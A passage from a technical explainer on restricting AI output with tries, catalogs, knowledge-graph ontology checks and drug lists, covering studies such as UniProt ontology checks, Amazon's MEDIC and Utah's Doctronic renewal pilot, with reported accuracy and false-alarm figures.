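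Zhong and colleagues state that Instacart can add a category by updating the trie, without retraining the model. The update does allow the model to output the new category, but they didn't test how well it recommends categories that weren't in its training data. A new category's name is at least made of words the model was trained on. A new item's Semantic ID gives the model less information, although its first codes may be shared with similar items from training.

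Su and colleagues tested recommendations of new products on Amazon product reviews by leaving the newest 2% of products out of the training data. Without a constraint, the model never ranked the right new product first. When a trie restricted it to the new products, it did so in 4.29% of cases for beauty products, compared with 0.42% for random guessing. This restriction made the task considerably easier than in real use, where nobody knows beforehand that the customer wants a new product. A shop can therefore make new stock available to the model immediately, but recommendations for it will probably be poor until the next round of training.

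A deployer can also assemble a trie for each search. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Matching*, do this for online shopping by predicting which product categories a query refers to and joining the tries for those categories. This leaves the model fewer wrong products to choose from. But if the prediction misses the right category, the product the customer wants isn't in the trie, and the model can't name it.

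### What a deployer can do through a commercial interface

All these systems need direct control over the model's token probabilities. A deployer that rents a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic can usually send a schema but not a trie. It can still enforce a large catalog by narrowing it down first:

1. Ordinary search software finds the catalog entries that best match the request, drops the ineligible ones and keeps, say, the top 50.
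2. The deployer puts the descriptions of these candidates in the prompt and their codes in an enum, along with "none of these".
3. The model picks one.
4. The deployer's software looks up the chosen code in the live database before it acts, because the item may have sold out in the meantime.

The "none of these" option matters because an enum without it forces the model to pick something even when every candidate is wrong.

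If each request has a different enum, the provider must compile a new schema each time, which can add seconds. A deployer can avoid this by numbering the candidates from 1 to 50 in the prompt and putting only the numbers in the enum. The schema then stays the same, so the provider can reuse its compiled version. The deployer's software translates the number the model picks back into a code. If a search returns only 30 candidates, the software must also reject the numbers from 31 to 50.

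In *RASC+*, Mukherjee (2026) tested a similar approach at Oracle Health on clinical value sets. A value set lists all the medical codes that represent one concept, such as every code that counts as diabetes in a quality report. Search software collected an average of 791 candidate codes per set, and GPT-5 selected the ones that belonged by returning their numbers. Precision is the share of chosen codes that were correct, and recall is the share of correct codes that the system found.

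| Method | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o writes codes from memory | 16.9% | 10.0% |
| Older classifier chooses from the original candidates | 27.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 chooses from a larger set of candidates | 62.5% | 61.3% |

Some of the improvement over GPT-4o comes from using a newer model, but the older classifier also did far better than GPT-4o, which often generated codes that weren't in the reference database.

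### A search miss limits accuracy

The model can't choose an item that the search didn't find. When there is one right answer,

P(right answer) = P(it is among the candidates) × P(the model picks it, given that it is there)

If the search finds the right product for 90% of requests and the model then picks it 95% of the time, the system is right 85.5% of the time. A model that always picked the right product when the search found it would raise this only to 90%.

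In Mukherjee's test, the candidates included 73.0% of the right codes on average, so GPT-5 could not select the other 27.0%. It selected 75.7% of the right codes that were included. (Multiplying 73.0% by 75.7% doesn't give 61.3%, because each figure is an average over value sets of very different sizes.) Candidate searches for diagnosis coding miss a similar share. *KREL* (2026) compared four ways of finding candidate codes for a clinical note, and all of them found between 70.6% and 73.4% of the right codes, with about 470 candidates per note.

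A longer list of candidates is more likely to include the right codes, but it makes choosing among them harder. Mukherjee's improved search raised the share of right codes that appeared among the candidates from 55.3% to 73.0%, but about 94% of the candidates for a typical set were wrong. The older classifier, which Mukherjee didn't retrain for the longer lists, did slightly worse with them than with the original lists. Long lists can also exceed what fits in a prompt. Mukherjee split lists of more than 1,200 candidates into parts, so GPT-5 never compared candidates from different parts.

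A deployer should measure the search separately from the model. One way is to run the search on a few hundred past requests with known answers and count how often the right item is among the candidates. If the right item is missing for 10% of the requests, the deployer should improve the search, because changing the prompt, the schema or the model won't correct those cases.

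## What do checks against a knowledge graph catch and miss?

A catalog can show that an item exists. A knowledge graph also records how items are related, so software can use it to check whether a query or statement combines real items in a sensible way. Experiments with GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 suggested that such checks greatly improve answers to questions about company data. A larger study from October 2026, which also counted how often the checks rejected correct answers, found a much smaller benefit.

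### Rules about kinds of things

A knowledge graph consists of triples. Each triple has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Ward 3 – stocks – AB-250". The ontology adds rules about them. A toy ontology for the hospital might have these:

- Class: AB-250 is an antibiotic, and every antibiotic is a drug.
- Domain: whatever stocks something is a ward.
- Range: whatever a ward stocks is a drug.
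- Disjointness: no drug is a ward.

To answer a question about the graph, a model usually writes a query in SPARQL, the standard query language for such graphs, and software runs it. The checks test the query, or the entities it matches, against the rules. The table adapts an example from *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026). A question mark in a query stands for the unknown.

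| Question | Model's query | Check | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which wards stock AB-250? | `AB-250 stocks ?ward` | Flag: AB-250 is a drug, and only wards stock things | Caught: the query is backwards |
| What is the shelf life of AB-250? | `AB-250 shelfLife ?months` | Flag: the ontology doesn't declare "shelfLife", though the data use it | False alarm: the query is right |
| Which wards have ordered AB-250? | `?ward stocks AB-250` | Pass: every type fits | Missed: a ward can stock a drug without having ordered it |

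A check's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags. The backwards query would also return no results, so the deployer could notice that error without an ontology.

### Rules for inferring facts and rules for rejecting them

Most ontologies use OWL, the Web Ontology Language, whose rules are for deriving new facts. Suppose the graph contains "Central Pharmacy – stocks – AB-250" but doesn't record what kind of thing Central Pharmacy is. OWL software applies the domain rule and concludes that Central Pharmacy is a ward. It reports no error, because OWL uses an open-world reading, which treats anything the graph doesn't state as unknown.

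A check needs the closed-world reading, which treats the graph as complete and anything it doesn't state as false. Under this reading, Central Pharmacy isn't a ward because the graph doesn't list it as one, so the same triple breaks the same rule. Both readings find an error only when there is a contradiction. For example, if the graph listed Central Pharmacy as a drug, OWL software would also find an error, since no drug is a ward.

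Closed-world checks treat anything the ontology doesn't define as an error, so they can reject correct output because of gaps that were harmless in the ontology's original use. Such gaps are common. Orzechowski and colleagues cite a crawl of public linked data in which 14.3% of triples used properties that none of the crawled vocabularies defined.

SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, avoids this confusion because its rules are constraints from the start. The World Wide Web Consortium, which also maintains OWL, made it a standard in 2017. This SHACL rule requires every drug in the graph to have exactly one maximum dose, written as a decimal number:

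```
ex:DrugShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Drug ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path ex:maxDailyDose ;
    sh:minCount 1 ;
    sh:maxCount 1 ;
    sh:datatype xsd:decimal ] .
```

If an OWL ontology says that every drug has a maximum dose and the graph gives none for AB-250, OWL software assumes that the dose exists but is unrecorded, while a SHACL validator reports it as missing. Missing and surplus values seem to be the most common violations. *xpSHACL* (2025) ran one set of rules over 431 published ontologies and found 78,022 violations of minimum or maximum counts, compared with 13,792 values of the wrong type.

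SHACL is useful when a model adds data to a graph. *OntoLogX* (2025) describes a system that turns cybersecurity logs into small graphs, validates each one with SHACL and sends any errors back to the model, as in the retry loop for JSON. In *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026), a SHACL check showed that the entry for a model called AlchemBERT lacked its training dataset, and a second language model filled the gap from the original sources. The validator then confirmed that the entry had a dataset, but a rule that only counts datasets can't confirm that it is the right one.

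A SHACL validator may also miss facts that the ontology only implies, such as Central Pharmacy being a ward. *SHACL Validation in the Presence of Ontologies* (2025) and *Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere* (2026) address this by rewriting the constraints to take the ontology into account.

### Large gains on insurance questions

The case for using ontologies with company data rests largely on work by data.world, a company that sells a data catalog built on knowledge graphs. Its paper *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023) tests GPT-4 on 13 tables from a standard data model for insurers, using 43 questions such as the average time to settle a claim. For each question, GPT-4 wrote SQL from the table definitions and, separately, SPARQL from an ontology of the insurance business. Software translated the SPARQL into SQL for the same tables.

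| Questions | SQL, correct | Knowledge graph, correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 43 | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Simple, up to 4 tables | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| Metrics, up to 4 tables | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| Simple, more than 4 tables | 0% | 35.7% |
| Metrics, more than 4 tables | 0% | 38.5% |

The ontology gave the model business concepts and relations in plain terms, while the SQL prompt had only the table definitions, so the comparison doesn't show that graphs themselves are better than tables. A fairer test would have given the model the same explanations in both cases. Sequeda and colleagues partly accept this, and they mainly conclude that companies should invest in such context.

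GPT-4's errors in SQL were invented column names, values and links between tables, while in SPARQL it used real terms but connected them wrongly. For example, a claim in this ontology is made against a "policy coverage detail", which belongs to a policy, but a model could easily link the claim directly to the policy.

An ontology can catch this error because it defines the range of "against" as a coverage detail. Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, used this idea to build the Ontology-based Query Check. Six of its eight rules test whether the relations in a query are declared and whether their domains and ranges are compatible. The other two flag queries that return internal identifiers, which business users can't read. The checker uses no language model. When it finds an error, it outputs a message such as "The property :against has range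 :PolicyCoverageDetail, but its object ?policy is a :Policy", and GPT-4 rewrites the query. After three failed repairs, the system returns "unknown".

With the check and repairs, 72.55% of answers were correct, 8% were "unknown" and 19.44% were wrong. The best comparison is probably with the 54.2% correct from the year before, with no check, which makes the gain about 18 points. The paper reports a gain of 30 points because it compares with the 42.88% correct at the first try, but that figure leaves out correct queries that the check wrongly flagged.

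That is still a large improvement, but some of it has little to do with ontologies. The two rules about readable output accounted for 30% of all rule violations. Allemang and Sequeda also didn't include a control in which GPT-4 tried again without the checker's message, or report how often the check flagged correct queries. They state that the check and repair loop are part of data.world's commercial product, so the company had an interest in the result.

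### A larger test that counted false alarms

Orzechowski and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake. Their main test used the reviewed part of UniProt, a public protein database whose ontology declares domains, ranges and disjoint classes. Seven models each answered 210 test questions three times: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and five open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models worked as agents that could run queries and see the results before answering. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query that software could check. Each question had a known correct answer, and the team registered its main comparisons before running any test question.

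They built checks from three kinds of ontology:

- The curated ontology is the one that UniProt's own experts publish, used without changes.
- The data-derived ontology is a summary of the graph. It allows a combination of classes and relations if the data contain it at least five times.
- Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the model-written ontologies from a similar summary, for less than a dollar each. Some versions hid the real names, so that the model couldn't simply recall UniProt's published ontology.

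The table shows the results on the models' real answers. After each flag, the model got one chance to revise its answer. The same model also acted as the judge, reviewing the question, query, results and answer.

| Check | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Flags that were right | Answers fixed / spoiled by the retry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag empty results | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% | 2 / 0 |
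| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% | 28 / 5 |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% | 3 / 1 |
| Model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% | 40 / 83 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 15.5% | Not run |

Since 15.5% of the answers were wrong, a check that flagged answers at random would be right about 15.5% of its flags. For the curated ontology, 17.1% of flags were right, a difference that could be due to chance. The data-derived ontology's flags were right almost twice as often as random ones, but they caught only one wrong answer in twelve. The model-written ontologies with hidden names performed similarly, catching 5.0% of wrong answers and flagging 1.8% of correct ones. Results varied widely among the three versions written from real names. Two caught under 9% of wrong answers, while the third caught 43.4% but also flagged 24.3% of correct ones.

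Retrying the answers flagged by the curated check fixed more than it spoiled, because the models usually kept their correct answers when asked to reconsider. But the gain was only 23 answers in 3,383, or 0.7 percentage points, and a typical retry took about 66,000 tokens and 46 seconds. The judge found many more errors, but its feedback led models to abandon 83 correct answers while fixing 40 wrong ones. A deployer might do better to send the judge's flags to a person than back to the model.

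The team also tested whether the checker's explanation helps the model more than the message "Please re-check your answer." The explanation fixed 28.3% of the flagged wrong answers, compared with 20.2% for the short message, but it also made slightly more correct answers wrong. The registered test found no clear difference between the two.

### What a flag is worth

The value of a flag depends on how common wrong answers are. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are right is then

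w · c / (w · c + (1 − w) · f)

Suppose 25% of answers are wrong and the rates measured on UniProt stay the same. Out of 1,000 answers, 250 are wrong and 750 correct.

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random flags on 17% of answers | 43 | 128 | 25% |
| Curated ontology | 47 | 126 | 27% |
| Data-derived ontology | 21 | 26 | 44% |
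| Model as judge | 101 | 122 | 45% |

A person who reviewed all 173 answers that the curated check flagged would find 47 errors, compared with about 43 in 173 answers picked at random.

A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by the ratio of c to f. For the curated check, that ratio is 18.9 / 16.8, or about 1.1, so a flag barely changes the odds. Orzechowski and colleagues mention a Google rule that false positives must make up less than 10% of a code-checking tool's flags, because programmers ignore tools that raise too many false alarms. If 25% of answers are wrong, meeting that standard requires a ratio of at least 27.

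The share of wrong answers a check catches and the share of correct answers it flags are not fixed for a given ontology, so a deployer has to measure both on its own questions. On 170 UniProt questions written by people, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 11.8% right. The curated check caught 34.3% of the wrong answers and flagged 11.7% of the correct ones, and its flags were right 8.7 percentage points more often than random flags. On questions written by people about Rhea, a database of chemical reactions, the same kind of check was no better than random.

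### Artificial errors are easier to catch

The researchers also deliberately put errors into correct queries. They invented identifiers, swapped in terms of another type, and changed the meaning of queries while keeping their form, for example by replacing a minimum with a maximum. The curated check caught 60.1% of the errors that changed the answer, three times its rate on real mistakes. It also flagged 15.0% of correct queries. The data-derived check caught 75.6% of the errors that changed the answer and flagged 9.7% of correct queries.

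Retrying whenever a query returned no results caught 79.2% of these planted errors with no false alarms. Invented identifiers and mismatched types usually produce an empty result, which an agent can notice without a checker. Real wrong answers almost always came with plausible results. A vendor that tests its checker on planted errors can therefore report a high catch rate that is weak evidence of how the checker performs in real use.

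The comparison between the two ontologies also favors the data-derived one, because the team generated the type swaps from the same data summary as that ontology. Nearly all of the swaps therefore broke its rules by design. Among swaps between closely related terms, the team found no clear difference in catch rate between the two ontologies.

Neither of these ontologies caught any of the changes in meaning. The judge caught all 41 it was given, because it could compare the query with the question.

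### Why correct answers fail and wrong ones pass

To find the cause of the false alarms, the researchers switched on the curated ontology's rules in stages, again on real answers.

| Rules in use | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Class, domain and range | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| The same, plus disjointness | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| All, including "every term must be declared" | 18.9% | 16.8% |

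Class rules caused almost no false alarms. The domain and range rules, which most resemble the ones in the insurance study, were right no more often than random flags. Disjointness rules changed nothing. Two people examined 32 false alarms without knowing which model had produced each answer. Most came from terms that the ontology doesn't declare, like "shelfLife" in the hospital example, and most of the others came from the closed-world reading.

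Published ontologies can also contradict their own data. UniProt's ontology declares that the property "maximum" holds decimal numbers, but all 139 of its values are integers. Rhea's ontology omits four properties that its data use between 15,032 and 90,295 times each, so the check will always reject correct queries that use them.

The misses have a different cause. Among 64 wrong answers that no check flagged, the two reviewers agreed that 21 followed a wrong path through the graph and 13 used a wrong filter or scope. These queries were like the one that looked for wards stocking AB-250 when the user had asked who ordered it. Correcting the ontology wouldn't help, because its rules describe which combinations make sense in general, not what a particular user asked.

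The ontology in the model's prompt also affects how many errors a check catches. The curated check caught 14.3 percentage points fewer of the remaining errors when the prompt contained the curated ontology than when it contained the data-derived one, presumably because a model given the rules breaks them less often. This fits LinkedIn's experience that validators work best with information the query's writer lacked. A deployer could therefore put one ontology in the prompt and check with another. With the data-derived ontology in the prompt and the curated one as the check, a retry raised accuracy on UniProt by about 1 point.

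### Results on private data

A deployer's own graph may differ a lot from a public database, so the team also tested a small corporate graph and a private graph with nearly a billion triples. On the corporate graph, the check based on the curated ontology flagged 20.5% to 25.9% of correct answers, depending on the model, while the check based on the data-derived ontology flagged almost none. Using the data-derived ontology in the prompt and the curated one for the check lowered Qwen3.8's accuracy on the corporate graph by 3.8 points.

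The curated check did worse on the private graph, where it flagged between 56.3% and 72.8% of correct answers, while the data-derived check again raised almost no false alarms. The curated check failed mostly because 94.2% of the triples used an identifier other than the ontology's own, usually a renamed version of a term the ontology declared.

After an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms to the names in the data, the false-alarm rate rose to between 69.7% and 85.1%, possibly because the software could now apply domain and range rules to terms it had not recognized before. Nobody outside the team can examine the private graph, so this result deserves less weight than those on public data. But it suggests that a company shouldn't assume its ontology describes its database just because it owns both.

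### How both sets of results can be right

The insurance study found a gain of 18 to 30 points, and the UniProt study found about one. Several differences probably explain this:

- GPT-4 in 2024 wrote a query from a single prompt and never saw its results. The 2026 agents ran their queries and could correct many type errors before any check saw them.
- Data.world's team mapped its ontology directly to the 13 tables, so the two matched. UniProt's ontology and data don't fully match.
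- The insurance benchmark counted internal identifiers as wrong answers, so rules against them raised the score. In the UniProt study, identifiers were often the right answer.
- The insurance study reported only the accuracy of the whole system, which can rise even if many individual flags are wrong.

Orzechowski and colleagues also applied the published rules of the Ontology-based Query Check to their own agents' answers. Together, the eight rules flagged 87.8% of wrong answers and 90.2% of correct ones, presumably because of the two rules against identifiers. Without those two, the check flagged 34.8% of wrong answers and 22.1% of correct ones. Its flags were right 6.9 percentage points more often than random flags, so the original idea has some value on this data, though far less than the 2024 accuracy figures suggest.

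A deployer with a carefully mapped ontology and a weak model may still see large gains. A deployer using a current agent should first test the check on a few hundred questions with known answers and compare the results with those from retrying whenever a query returns nothing. If the check flags many correct answers, a summary of the data is an easy way to find the undeclared terms and mismatched types responsible.

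### Restricting a model to paths in the graph

All the checks so far act after the model has written a query. The model can also write its reasoning as a path through the graph, with a mask that allows only real paths. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, do this with a trie:

1. Software identifies the entities in the question and collects every path of up to two steps that starts from them.
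2. It turns the paths into text and stores their tokens in a trie, which takes about 0.3 seconds per question.
3. A small model, trained for this task, writes ten paths. The trie masks every token that would leave the graph. After each path the mask is off, and the model suggests an answer.
4. A larger general model reads the ten paths and suggested answers and writes the final answer.

On WebQSP, a set of fairly simple questions about the public knowledge graph Freebase, ChatGPT gave at least one correct answer for 59.3% of questions on its own and 92.6% with this system. On the harder set CWQ, the score rose from 34.7% to 72.7%.

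The mask guarantees that every path exists in the knowledge graph. Without it, on CWQ, the share of correct answers that came with a real path fell to 48.1%, but the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. In one case the system correctly answered that the football player JaMarcus Russell is from Mobile, Alabama, but supported this with a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa. On CWQ, the mask mainly helps an auditor trace the evidence. On WebQSP, it also improved the answers.

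A path can exist in the graph and still not answer the question. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, the system followed a real path from a government position she held to its jurisdiction and answered "Queensland" instead of South Brisbane. Training the small model makes such errors less common. When Luo and colleagues used an untrained Llama 3.1 8B with the same mask, the system scored 28.3% on WebQSP, less than half of ChatGPT's score without any paths. The untrained model's paths were all real, but many were evidently irrelevant and misled the general model.

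The limit on path length can also make the mask rule out the right path, just as the formulary mask rules out AB-875. If each entity has 50 relations, there are about 2,500 paths of two steps and 125,000 of three, so building the trie without a limit soon takes a lot of computation. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) tested the method with a limit of two steps, although many of its questions need longer paths.

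In *Decoding on Graphs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rebuild the trie after each step instead of listing whole paths in advance. They allow any triple that touches an entity the model has already visited. The model can reason freely between triples and needs no special training. With the same prompts, the mask raised accuracy on CWQ by 2.3 to 3.4 points for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The test left out questions whose answers weren't in the graph, where a mask could only have lowered accuracy.

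On another set of questions, Li and colleagues could compare the models' triples with the correct reasoning. Without the mask, 11% to 20% of the triples didn't exist or didn't connect to earlier ones. With the mask, none had either fault, but the triples scored only 69 to 80 out of 100 for matching the correct ones, on a measure that penalizes both missing and surplus triples.

Later methods try to make the permitted paths more relevant, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) review several in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*. FiDeLiS scores candidate steps for relevance as well as connection. Conformal Path Reasoning uses past questions to choose a set of paths, with a statistical guarantee that holds only if new questions resemble the old ones. Liu and colleagues point out that none of these checks establishes that a path fits the question.

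*Ontology-Guided Evidence Path Inference for Multi-hop Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2026) uses the ontology for this purpose. Its system predicts what type of answer the question needs, then favors final relations that lead to that type. If it predicted "electoral district" for the question about Bligh, it could rule out Queensland, which is a state. A path to the district where Bligh lives would also lead to the right type, but the answer would be wrong if she represented a different district.

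## What happened when AI was tied to drug databases and approved drug lists?

Pharmacies hold two kinds of records that can restrict a model. A drug database describes each product, such as its strength and how patients take it. An approved list names the drugs the software may handle. Amazon Pharmacy used a database to check the instructions patients receive with their medicines, and the number of errors its pharmacists had to send back fell by a third. Utah used a list to limit a system that renews prescriptions. The early results are fairly good, but they come from doctors at the company behind the system, and the list does not resolve most of the medical questions.

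### How MEDIC writes a direction

Doctors often write instructions in shorthand, such as "1 tab po bid". At Amazon Pharmacy, a technician retypes them in plain language and a pharmacist checks the result. If the pharmacist finds an error and sends the prescription back before the drug reaches the patient, the pharmacy counts it as a near-miss. Some of these errors are dangerous. In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of methotrexate capsules meant to be taken once a week, where a patient could die if the technician types "once daily".

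Their system, MEDIC, suggests a plain-language direction to the technician. It works in three stages, and the language model never composes the direction itself:

1. Hundreds of pharmacy rules expand the abbreviations and correct typing errors.
2. DistilBERT, a small language model, labels the parts of the cleaned-up text: the verb, the dose, the route (such as "by mouth"), the frequency, and five kinds of extra information, such as the reason for taking the drug.
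3. Ordinary software fills in missing parts from a drug catalog where it can, then puts all the parts in a fixed order.

Suppose a doctor prescribes AB-250 with the note "1 tab po bid". The first stage turns this into "1 tablet by mouth twice daily". The model labels the dose, route and frequency but finds no verb. The catalog gives "take" as the verb for this tablet, so the software suggests "Take 1 tablet by mouth twice daily."

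Pharmacy specialists labeled 1,000 real directions to train the model, and software recombined their parts into 10,000 artificial ones. On a test set of another 10,000 artificial directions, the model mislabeled 6 of 160,484 parts. This result overstates the model's accuracy on real directions, because the same procedure generated the test and training data.

The catalog combines three sources. RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, is the base. OpenFDA, the FDA's public data service, supplies new drug codes that RxNorm doesn't have yet. Amazon's pharmacists and technicians maintain the third source. For each drug, the catalog lists the ingredients, the strength and the parts that a direction must contain. It also gives default values for some parts, such as "chew" instead of "take".

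### Five reasons to stop

If any of five rules applies, MEDIC makes no suggestion and the technician types the direction without help. The examples are invented and assume that AB-250 is a tablet.

| MEDIC stops if | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A part contradicts the catalog | "Apply 1 tablet daily", when the catalog says "take" |
| A part has more than one value | "Take 1 tablet in the morning and 2 at bedtime" |
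| There is a dose but no verb | "1 tablet daily", for a drug with no default verb |
| There is no frequency | "Take 1 tablet by mouth" |
| There is no dose, and the drug is a tablet or capsule | "Take by mouth daily" |

The software uses the drug catalog to fill gaps in a prescription, but not to override it. If a prescription for a tablet has no verb, the software adds "take". If the verb is "apply", the software stops instead of replacing it. The doctor may have typed the wrong word, the model may have mislabeled it, or the doctor may have meant a cream and picked the tablet by mistake. In the last case, "Take 1 tablet daily" would be a well-formed direction for the wrong product. The software can detect only that the two sources conflict, while a technician can read the whole prescription or ask for clarification.

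### MEDIC's advantage came from declining

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two other systems on 1,200 prescriptions, and human reviewers counted the suggestions that would have caused a near-miss. T5, a small model that the team had trained on 1.5 million pairs of original and pharmacist-approved directions, made 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31). Claude 2.1, a general model from 2023 that received ten examples in its prompt, made 4.38 times as many (3.13 to 6.64). One of its errors was an extra bedtime dose of insulin that could have been lethal.

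MEDIC answered only about 80% of the prescriptions. On the ones it answered, T5 made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC (0.33 to 0.92). Amazon keeps the error rates confidential, but where the errors fell can be worked out from the ratios. In this table, MEDIC's total is set at 100.

| System | Errors where MEDIC answered | Errors where MEDIC declined | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEDIC | 100 | 0 | 100 |
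| T5 | 58 | 93 | 151 |

About 62% of T5's errors fell among the fifth of prescriptions that MEDIC declined to answer. T5 was about six times as likely to make an error on these prescriptions as on the rest. The paper rounds the share of prescriptions MEDIC answered to the nearest 20%, so the true factor could be from about 4 to 14, even before sampling error. T5 couldn't have found these cases by itself, because its confidence scores stayed misleadingly high on them.

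The stopping rules therefore detect hard prescriptions fairly well. As a check on T5's output, they would have caught about 62% of its errors with a false-alarm rate of about 20%, which is much better than the ontology checks did on UniProt. A pharmacy could keep MEDIC's rules and let T5 write every direction that passes them. By these figures, the combination would make 42% fewer errors than MEDIC.

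The zero in the table makes MEDIC look better than it is, because the offline test didn't count the mistakes technicians make when they type the directions MEDIC declines. Technicians probably make more mistakes on the hard directions.

In a test in Amazon's live pharmacy, near-misses involving directions fell by 33% (26% to 40%) after MEDIC replaced the previous system. Technicians also accepted suggestions more often and edited them less. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the same time may have contributed.

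MEDIC also checks the technician's typing. It extracts the parts of the original and typed directions, compares them, and warns the technician if they differ. In a test on 795 past near-misses, it flagged 95.1% of the errors. Every case contained an error, so the test couldn't measure the false-alarm rate. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that performance in live use differed from the offline figure.

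The models in this study are very old, and the comparison with Claude wasn't quite fair even at the time. MEDIC had the drug catalog, while the researchers told Claude that no further information was available. When they added catalog details to the prompts for Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, the answers to some invented prescriptions improved, but a complex one remained difficult. Current models would surely make fewer mistakes, so MEDIC's rules might now stop many directions that a model could handle. But no model can work out how often a patient should take a drug if the doctor didn't write it down and it isn't in the catalog.

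### Drug names in reports of side effects

Much of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs for harmful effects, is reading and summarizing reports. A model that summarizes a report might name the wrong drug. Hakim and colleagues designed guardrails for this work that check drug names in generated text against a dictionary.

Like the toy formulary, a dictionary can't catch a real drug name in the wrong place. Software can catch some of these errors by also comparing the names in the summary with those in the original report. This comparison still fails if a patient took both AB and CD and developed a rash after CD, but the summary attributes the rash to AB.

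This last kind of error is probably the most important. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies published up to March 2026. In studies of clinical notes, models were consistently better at finding drugs and symptoms than at judging whether one had caused the other, which is what drug safety work has to establish. Giving models access to reference data helped a lot in some tests, in one case raising data retrieval accuracy from 8.3% to 78.3%. Most of the studies used past data or benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports narrow, supervised uses.

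The review also found that models tend to flag too many drug interactions. In one study, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude often reported interactions that weren't in the reference standard.

### Utah's list of 192 drugs

MEDIC only rewrites what a doctor has already ordered, but in January 2026 Utah let an AI system take part in deciding whether to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the program the first state-approved one of its kind in the country. Doctronic, which already offered an online health assistant, runs the system. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain rules so that companies can test AI products, and it did so for a 12-month pilot.

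The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew only drugs on a 192-entry formulary, which includes blood pressure drugs, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamins. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Although the title calls it a draft, all parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

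The formulary leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Independent doctors and pharmacists reviewed it before the launch, and the state removed several more drugs on their advice.

A fixed list is particularly useful when users try to manipulate the model. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports on its pilot updates page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that outside testers found potential weaknesses under deliberate attack. It adds that "hard stops" prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorization. If such a stop is ordinary software that compares the drug's name with the list, a user who talks the model into approving an opioid still won't get one. The list has 192 entries, so it would also fit easily into an enum.

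However, the list is less detailed than the toy formulary with its four codes. Each entry gives a drug name, one or two diagnoses and a class, but almost none gives a strength or form. Software can use the list to confirm that prednisone is approved, but not that a requested dose or length of treatment is suitable.

### From photograph to renewal

Under the agreement, a renewal goes through these steps:

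1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and sends a photo of the prescription label or pill bottle.
2. The system reads the patient's name, the drug and the dose from the photo. If it can't read them or the name doesn't match, it turns the patient away.
3. It looks up the patient's latest prescriptions through Surescripts, a network that connects US doctors and pharmacies and holds records of the drugs that patients have received.
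4. It asks the patient about the condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent medical events and laboratory tests.
5. It applies clinical guidelines to the answers, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

If step 3 finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a licensed provider. This resembles MEDIC's first stopping rule. For example, if the bottle is labeled 250 mg and the newer record lists 500 mg, the doctor may have raised the dose or entered the wrong one. The AI isn't allowed to choose between the two doses, since choosing wrongly would change the treatment plan.

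Matching records are weaker evidence than they seem because the bottle and the pharmacy record come from the same prescription. They will agree even if a hospital doctor told the patient last week to stop taking the drug, and the system won't escalate the case unless the patient mentions it.

The interaction check has a similar weakness. A pharmacy record doesn't show aspirin bought at a supermarket, so the system has to ask the patient. The agreement requires a review of all the patient's medicines and supplements for harmful interactions, but it doesn't name a database for this. If the language model does the review from memory, it may raise the false alarms that Kim and colleagues describe.

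Human review decreases over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each AI-approved renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months, all from the first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* are both based on the state's data sheet. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The table scales the results to 1,000 requests, although the sample was small.

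| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
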